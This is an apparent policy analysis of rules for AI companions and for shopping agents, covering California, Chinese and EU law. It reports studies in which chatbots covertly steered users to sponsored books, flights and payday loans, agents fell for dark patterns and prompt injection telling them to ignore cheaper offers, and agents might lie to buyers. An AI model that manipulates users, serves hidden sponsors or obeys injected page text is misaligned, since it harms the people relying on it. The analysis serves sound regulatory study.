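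The auditor mainly checks whether the provider has policies and practices for complying with the law and follows them. The report must describe the tests behind each safeguard, but the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat those tests or to talk to the companion while posing as a 14-year-old. The audit could therefore miss that a well-documented test measured the wrong things.

A related law sets rules for the auditors. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts such audits must register with the state from January 1, 2029. Auditors may not examine their own work, assign anyone who worked on the same product for the provider in the previous 12 months, or seek a job with the provider during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterward. Dropping that rule was a mistake, because an auditor who hopes to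 be hired by the provider soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient.

The law gives the public fairly little information. A provider must publish a general description of its child safety measures and, within 90 days of receiving an audit, a high-level summary of the results. California's attorney general receives a more detailed summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The law doesn't require a provider to publish or file its risk assessment. The July version would have sent every audit report to the attorney general and given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data, which would have made it easier to compare companions.

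Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a provider negligently skipped an assessment and 10,000 children used the product, the maximum would be $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm if a provider failed to put the required protections in place, but not over a missing assessment or audit. Emotional harm counts in such a suit only if it amounts to serious distress.

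### Approval before launch

In the Brookings brief *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes that regulators treat AI companions as a public health problem. American law makes companies prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but it rarely requires this for software. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would have regulators judge a product by its impact instead, so a companion sold for fun could need approval because of its effects on people's health. The company would have to show that the companion has working guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships.

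A strong argument for this approach is that a company that makes its companion less clingy may lose users to one that doesn't, so few companies will do it alone. A rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. But the same argument would support a simple ban on companions pleading with users to stay, so it doesn't by itself show that companions need approval as drugs do.

A dose is harder to define for a companion than for a drug. A doctor can prescribe 20 milligrams twice a day, but an hour of chatting about football is presumably a different dose from an hour about a divorce, and users decide how much they chat. A higher dose doesn't always have a stronger effect, either. In the month-long British trial, a moderately warm model created more attachment than the warmest one. Most trials have also tested only 5 to 15 minutes a day, so a regulator can learn little from them about someone who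 chats for three hours. It could require tests at the usage level of the heaviest tenth of users. For children, it could approve a companion only up to the daily use that the provider had tested. California's two-hour limit looks a bit like a maximum dose, but no published trial seems to have tested two hours a day.

A drug trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked, such as survival after five years. Only one of Bernstein's three requirements, the one about guardrails, can be checked largely by reading the companion's replies. The other two require studies of people, and no company can prove that its product never displaces a friendship.

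Non-inferiority trials, a method from drug research, would help. In these trials, a company shows that its product isn't worse than a comparison product by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Suppose 20% of people who use a well-designed companion stay longer than they planned, and the regulator will accept anything below 25%. If a new companion is just as good, its provider would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that it stays within the limit. A trial of that size is manageable, although it wouldn't provide evidence about rare harms.

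Regulators also weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits. Patients accept nausea from a medicine that treats cancer, but there is no agreed way to weigh dependence on a companion against the pleasure of talking to it. A companion may already fall under medical device law if its provider claims that it treats depression.

### What counts as a new version?

An AI companion's model may change every month, whereas a drug stays the same after the company tests it. If a trial takes four weeks and the analysis another four, a provider that updates monthly will have changed the model about twice before it has a result.

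Bernstein argues that AI systems also change themselves by learning from the data they receive. The models behind most chatbots change only when a developer retrains or replaces them. But a companion's memory keeps growing, so the same model may treat a user differently after a year.

Small changes can matter as much as large ones. A provider could make a character jealous by adding one sentence to its instructions, without changing the model. California's test is whether an update materially changes functionality or performance, and it depends on the provider noticing such effects in advance. OpenAI might in good faith have called its sycophantic GPT-4o update immaterial.

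A better trigger would be a change in measured behavior. The provider would run the same quick tests on every update, however small, to check how the product handles goodbyes, whether it flatters users and how it replies to people in crisis. A marked change in the scores would require a full assessment. Medical device law offers a precedent. Since 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

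One rule in medical device law would not be worth copying. It lets many devices reach the market without full approval if the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Under a similar rule, a new AI companion could qualify by matching an existing app, even if that app sends messages pleading with users to stay.

### Recall after launch

Recall suits companions better than approval does, because many are already on the market, where approval of new products wouldn't cover them, and software is easy to change remotely. Bernstein compares this to "over-the-air" recalls, in which a car manufacturer fixes a defect with a remote update. OpenAI did something similar when it voluntarily withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary too, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because regulators can force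 them to. No American agency has a recall power designed for companions.

A regulator can order a recall only if it learns about the problem. Bernstein therefore proposes mandatory reports of adverse effects and of changes in how people use a product, such as the hours they spend with a companion. Providers already collect much of this data, so the extra cost should be modest. The reports would be particularly useful for detecting dependence, which a trial before launch may be too short to reveal.

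People have grieved when an update changed their AI companion. A recall order could therefore require the provider to remove pleading and threats immediately, but to give users notice before changing a character's whole personality.

Bernstein also argues that proposals to ban companions for minors, such as the GUARD Act, are really recalls, because a company can return to the market with a safer design. This comparison may make a ban sound less paternalistic, but it is only partly convincing. A recall normally follows evidence of a defect in a particular product. The GUARD Act would bar minors from every companion without such evidence, even those that had passed every available test, and a provider could serve minors again only with a product that was no longer a companion.

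The brief also understates the First Amendment risk. Bernstein expects courts to treat features such as sycophancy as product design and to uphold rules about them, but judges have barely begun to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, requiring companies to get government permission before releasing a companion could count as a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion. A duty to test a product and keep the results would probably be easier to defend.

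| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 1119 | Bernstein's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | All users, with extra rules for minors | Children | Children first, and possibly adults |
| When a check is due | At launch, after major changes and at user thresholds | Before a new or substantially modified release | Before launch and throughout the product's life |
| Who checks | The provider, then the provincial regulator | The provider, then an auditor if the company is large | A regulator |
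| Is dependence examined? | Only indirectly | Only if it causes a listed harm | Yes |
| Can a product be withdrawn? | Yes, by regulators or app stores | Through a court order | Yes, by recall |

### Delay and paperwork

Advance checks delay good changes as well as bad ones. If a provider discovers that its companion tells children to keep secrets, it should be able to fix this the same afternoon. Under SB 1119, it would first have to complete a risk assessment if the fix counted as a substantial modification. Lawmakers could let urgent safety fixes go out immediately and require the assessment within, say, 30 days. For an ordinary new feature, a delay of a few weeks seems a minor drawback. It would be a bigger one if a regulator had to approve every release and had a backlog of several months.

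Assessments can also become a formality. A provider that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, and California's law gives it a reason to. If the provider's risk assessment finds that an update is riskier for children, the provider must pay for an audit before release. Otherwise, it can release the update at once. Someone other than the provider should therefore check a sample of the assessments that found no added risk.

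Independent auditors are the usual answer to this problem, but the provider chooses and pays them. AB 1405 expressly accepts reasonable payment, and auditors who want to be hired again may avoid reporting problems. A state could collect a fee from providers and assign the auditors itself. It could also have auditors use ordinary accounts to run conversations the provider hasn't seen, which would reveal more than reading its policies. California may develop some of this expertise under another new law, SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

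The industry doesn't reject assessments altogether. In a letter on a parallel bill, AB 2023, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) welcomed the general approach of letting young people use AI with protections such as impact assessments. It opposed SB 1119 because it considered the bill's rules too prescriptive and burdensome.

### Small companies and small apps

Checks cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. A $300,000 audit would take 15% of a year's revenue at a company that earned $2 million, but 0.06% at one that earned $500 million. The American Innovators Network made this objection to SB 1119 on behalf of startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If only large companies could afford to launch companions, users would have fewer alternatives to a manipulative one.

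California's revenue threshold answers the objection, but an app with five million teenage users and $50 million in revenue won't need an audit until 2032, even if children are far more attached to it than to a large company's homework helper. Small companies must still do the risk assessment, but no independent auditor has to review it.

China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users reflects how many people a product could harm, but not how much each person uses it. An app with 90,000 users who each chat for two hours a day would fall below the threshold, despite accounting for 180,000 hours of conversation daily. An app with 300,000 users who each chat for five minutes a day would cross it with only 25,000 hours. A law could set one threshold for users and another for total hours, and apply the stricter duties to any provider that crossed either. It should count all of a company's companions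 together, so that the company can't avoid the duties by splitting one app into several.

Strict rules may also drive people to apps that ignore them. Just Security warns that if users of China's closed characters move to smaller apps, regulators could go back to watching for harm after it happens. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. Bernstein wants Apple and Google to remove apps that break the rules from their American stores, and suggests payment restrictions as a second tool. These measures would stop most casual users, but a determined teenager could still reach the apps through a web browser.

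Staged release could make the checks affordable without exempting small apps altogether. A startup with 500 users might need only to pass automated tests and report serious incidents. Before passing 100,000 monthly users, it would have to study how its existing users were doing, and before passing a million it would need an independent audit. The Chinese rules require an assessment once a service has reached their thresholds. It would be stricter to make the provider stop accepting new users at each threshold until it had finished the assessment. This would also be fairer to startups than requiring full approval at launch, since a company would face the expensive checks only after it had customers to pay for them.

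## What rules would agents that buy and negotiate for people need?

An AI companion may harm someone over many months, through lost sleep or friendships, but an AI agent can cost its user $40 in seconds by booking a flight when a cheaper fare existed, and the user may never find out. An agent might steer its user toward whatever pays its provider, a seller might manipulate the agent, or the agent might manipulate other people on its user's behalf. These problems need different rules because a different party is responsible for each.

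Many people already use AI for shopping advice, but far fewer seem to let it pay for them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which most people were comfortable with AI advice but not ready to give an agent control of their money.

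### Assistants that steer their own users

Salvi and colleagues tested how well a chatbot can steer shoppers by having 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so about 20% of people would have chosen one by chance.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
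|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The data also fit a true reduction of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

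Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, while showing sponsored books first made little difference. A rule could therefore allow labelled advertisements beside an answer but forbid providers from having the model promote them in conversation. OpenAI has already promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

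The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people chose to keep them over a $1 bonus about as often as the others. Steering does more damage when the sponsored product is a bad deal. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues in which a travel site's chatbot had hidden instructions listing certain airlines as sponsors. When a user wanted to fly to Mumbai, the chatbot could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one from another airline for $500 to $700.

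Ten open models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates ranging from 17% to 81% by model. When the user had asked to book the cheaper flight, the models still brought up the sponsored one 42% of the time, and usually didn't make clear that it was sponsored. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were instructed to promote payday lenders, and did so in all 200 trials, although the user had described being in financial distress.

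These models are old or fairly small, so a current assistant might behave better. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time. A rule could require any assistant with sponsors to show such a table without being asked. That wouldn't protect someone who lets the agent book on its own, because nobody would read the table.

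An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers. Suppose an assistant asks a laptop buyer only about screen quality, because the sponsored laptop has an excellent screen. The buyer answers truthfully, never gets to say that battery life matters more, and receives a recommendation that fits the answers. An inspector who checked only the final ranking would find no boost for the sponsored laptop.

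### Sellers that manipulate the agent

Shopping sites can use the same dark patterns on agents as on people, such as adding insurance to the basket by default. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns. The patterns worked on agents in more than 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, and larger models were more susceptible. The benchmark scores whether the dark pattern worked separately from whether the agent completed the task, because an agent can book the right flight and still buy insurance that its user didn't want.

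*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found a lower rate, 41%, on test sites with a single dark pattern. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, including o3 and GPT-4o, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Sellers can also use tricks that no human customer would notice. In a prompt injection, text on a page instructs the agent, for example, to ignore cheaper offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested this tactic in a simulated market where some agents ordered food for customers and others represented restaurants. It also found that the customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so even without tricks, replying fast gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality.

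The platform that hosts the sellers may have its own reasons to influence an agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which six sellers choose how manipulative to make their product descriptions, while the platform chooses how much paid bids count in its ranking. A rule that covered only descriptions would not apply to the ranking.

Consumer law often judges a practice by whether it would mislead an average person. That test could fail to protect people who use agents, because a trick that works on a third of people may work on most agents. The law should treat deceiving someone's agent as deceiving that person, and should judge the practice by its effect on agents in common use. Providers should also have a duty to guard their agents against deception, since some sellers will be beyond the law's reach. They can test their agents against such tricks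 before release and fix the weaknesses they find.

### Agents that manipulate other people

Suppose a man tells his agent to sell his old car for as much as possible. The agent might falsely tell a buyer that someone else is coming at six with cash, or it might work out that she needs a car for a new job on Monday and exploit her anxiety. In both cases the agent serves its user well but harms the buyer.

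There is much less evidence on this problem. In the book experiment, chatbots that hid their intent doubled the rate expected by chance, and few people noticed. The same skill could presumably help a private seller. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies simulated markets with AI sellers and asks them each round whether they would exploit a weakness in the reputation system or follow the rules. An agent's answer may differ from what it does in a sale.

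Fraud law already applies to a seller who lies, but the man may not know that his agent lied. The provider is better placed to prevent such lies, so a rule could require it to take reasonable measures to stop an agent from inventing facts or making threats, even if the user asks for this. Bluffing is harder to regulate. A human buyer can call $300 her final offer and then pay $350, and few people would call that fraud. Banning every bluff would put people with agents at a disadvantage against human hagglers, so the rule should cover invented rival bids but not ordinary bargaining.

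### A $400 fare and a $440 fare

An agent might find two equivalent fares, at $400 and $440, when the seller of the $440 fare would pay the agent's provider $30 for the booking. If the agent books that fare, its user pays $40 more than necessary, and $30 of that goes to the provider.

Under a duty to disclose, the agent can propose the $440 fare as long as it mentions the $30 commission. The wording matters, because users learn far less from "We may earn a commission" than from "This costs $40 more than an equivalent flight, and we earn $30 if you take it". Disclosure is also useless to someone who lets the agent book without approval, unless the agent has to stop and ask first.

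Banning the commission removes the provider's reason to prefer the more expensive fare, but it doesn't require the agent to choose the cheaper one. The agent might still book the $440 fare because that offer arrived first. The provider would also need another source of income, probably a subscription. Someone who saves $40 every month would gladly pay $10 a month for the agent, but someone who flies once a year would pay $120 to save $40, losing $80. Britain banned commissions for financial advisers on new retail investments at the end of 2012, and critics complained that people with small savings then struggled to get advice.

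A duty of loyalty requires the agent to book the $400 fare because it is better for the user. The duty also forbids the provider from designing the search so that the agent never finds that fare. Loyalty can conflict with a ban on commissions. If the commission were $50 and the provider passed all of it on to the user, the $440 fare would cost the user $390. A loyal agent should then book that fare, but the ban would rule out the arrangement.

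| Rule | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent reveals the $30 | The user may overlook it or never see the $400 fare |
| Ban on the commission | The provider doesn't take the $30 | The agent may still choose the $440 fare carelessly |
| Duty of loyalty | The agent books the $400 fare | Fares that differ in more than price are hard to judge |

### The duty of loyalty

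A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to act in the interest of the person served, and not to harm that interest for one's own gain. It already binds lawyers, trustees and American investment advisers. A human agent who buys something for a client generally can't take a secret payment from the seller. The client can usually claim the payment even if the purchase was a good one. The agent may keep it only if the client agreed after learning the important facts.

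The duty would have to bind the AI agent's provider, because software can't owe duties or pay damages and so isn't an agent in this legal sense. Legal scholars developed the idea for online companies before AI agents were common. In 2016, Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users somewhat like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with users' best interests. The idea fits an AI agent better than a social network, because the user has expressly asked the agent to act for them.

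Critics call the duty vague, and it sometimes is. If the $440 flight leaves two hours later and includes a suitcase, a loyal agent might reasonably choose either flight. With human agents, courts ask whether the agent followed the client's instructions and acted honestly, and they don't demand a perfect choice. Regulators could add specific rules, such as requiring agents to show the cheapest fare that meets the user's criteria.

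Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal at a deeper level in 2019, arguing that a company can't be loyal to its users if its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. Listed asset managers owe duties to both clients and shareholders, but their clients pay them. The objection is strongest against an agent that is free for its user and funded by sellers.

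A duty of loyalty also makes little sense for a shop's own assistant, since nobody expects it to send customers to a rival. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for buyers owed them no such duty, largely because the dealers were plainly acting for themselves. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests a sensible division, in which general-purpose assistants work for the buyer and merchants use separate agents that disclose their commercial role. The duty would apply only to an agent that a provider presents as working for the user.

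Enforcement is difficult because people can't see the fares that an agent didn't show them, and hardly anyone would sue over $40. But a regulator could test for disloyalty without reading internal documents. It could offer an agent the same two test fares many times and vary at random which one pays the commission. The commission wouldn't affect a loyal agent's choices. With about 1,600 bookings in each condition, the regulator would have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent chose a fare 55% of the time when it paid the commission and 50% of the time when it didn't.

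The regulator would have to test the app, not the API. Access should be getting easier in Europe. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, notes that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. That status brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data.

### The Digital Fairness Act and manipulation

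The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation and add new rules for digital products. The directive dates from before personalisation, digital subscriptions and in-app purchases (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any business from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover a companion that makes adults feel guilty for saying goodbye. The companion wouldn't have to sell anything, because the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, as *Assessing the EU Digital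 Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out. Lawmakers should state that an "interface" includes a companion's replies, because the word suggests buttons and menus and may not otherwise cover them.

The proposal also blacklists practices that it treats as always unfair. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 items, ten of them dark patterns, including creating false impressions of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. The list also includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. This seems to cover a companion that pleads three times with a user who is trying to leave.

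The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist without a new law, much as New York's attorney general can add banned features. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole list, so that the Commission could also respond to new tricks outside digital products. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, there will probably be a dispute over how far the power can go, because EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

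Article 17 is weaker because it largely requires only an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default. It rejected the idea partly to avoid disrupting business models, although 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action preferred an opt-in. An off switch would work reasonably well for a companion's unprompted messages but is a poor remedy for dependence, because dependent users are among the least likely to use it.

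Article 13 of the proposal would ban harmful personalised prices based on profiling if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable. Adults can count as vulnerable because of a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgment. A provider that raised its fee for a user whose mother had just died might well break this rule, though it could argue that it didn't know because no employee had read the conversation.

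Sibony and colleagues welcome the new definition's recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied with the definition, because tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Ordinary loneliness might not be serious enough to meet the definition. The Commission's impact assessment included the option of a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the Commission left it out of the text. The text bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health information, but a companion could learn that someone is lonely without recording anything about their health.

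A rule on free trials could help people who become attached to a companion before they have paid for it. Under this rule, a paid contract would begin only if the customer expressly agreed at the end of the trial. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), the law professor Christoph Busch praises the rule but notes that a provider could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial.

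In certain cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### The Act's rules for agents

Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. Dolejš cites a law firm's view that this includes simple rule-based tools as well as AI. When people first use such an agent, they would have to choose one of three settings: approving every contract, approving only some, such as those above a certain price, or letting the agent act alone. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show key information such as the price and the seller's identity.

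The most important clause requires an agent to disclose any conflict of interest its provider has with the seller, such as a payment for proposing a contract. The agent must then get the user's approval, even if the user has let it act alone. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

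That description overstates the clause, which is a strong form of disclosure. In the fare example, the agent would have to reveal the $30 and wait for approval, but it could still propose the $440 fare. As William Fry describes it, the clause doesn't require the agent to mention the $400 fare. The book experiment suggests that many people would approve a sponsored choice even after disclosure. The clause would come much closer to requiring loyalty if the approval screen also had to show the price of the best unsponsored alternative.

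The clause gives providers a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. An agent funded by subscriptions could book flights while its user sleeps, but one funded by commissions would have to ask for approval each time. Constant requests might annoy people into approving everything, as cookie banners did, or into paying for an agent without sponsors. People who can't afford a subscription would keep getting the requests.

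According to Dolejš, Busch, whose research the Commission drew on, sees these rules as a way to keep agents from becoming "double agents". The rules mainly address agents that steer their own users. Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that arranged a loan or an investment, although a bad choice of either could cost the user far more than $40. The proposal also concerns what businesses do to consumers, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that lies to a private buyer on its user's behalf.

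The think tank CERRE had also asked lawmakers to settle whether contracts made through agents are valid and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. It suggested building consumer rights into the protocols that agents and shops use to communicate. A shop's system could then send the full price and cancellation terms in a standard form, which would make it harder for shops to use tricks on the page.

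### China's rules on agents

China introduced rules on AI agents in July 2026, the same month its Measures on companions took effect. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes them as part of a move from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. Most of the background she gives concerns security. Open-source agents had spread rapidly since late 2025, and researchers had found that attackers could steal passwords, extract company data and use prompt injection to make agents take unauthorised actions.

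Better security would help against sellers who plant instructions on their pages, but it wouldn't prevent the $30 commission, because the provider accepts it willingly. China's separate ban on manipulating people into unreasonable decisions is in the companion Measures, so it would apply to a shopping agent only if the agent also offered ongoing emotional interaction.

### Which rules can still come before mass use?

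AI shopping advice is already common, so rules on sponsored answers will have to change existing products, though providers have not yet built much of their business on covert persuasion. Agents that pay without asking are a better opportunity to set rules early, because a provider that has never earned commissions from such purchases has no revenue from them to protect and its users have not formed habits around them.

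That opportunity may not last. In August 2026, a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. As William Fry explains, the court held that, under federal anti-hacking law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. If other courts agree, shops will find it harder to keep independent agents out.

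The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on it. Busch and colleagues expect it to bind fully by 2030 at the latest, and agents could be routine by then. The EU could pass Article 26 separately and sooner, since it is short and few companies yet depend on what it restricts. In the United States, the FTC can already act against a provider that promises to find the best fare and secretly takes $30 to book a worse one.
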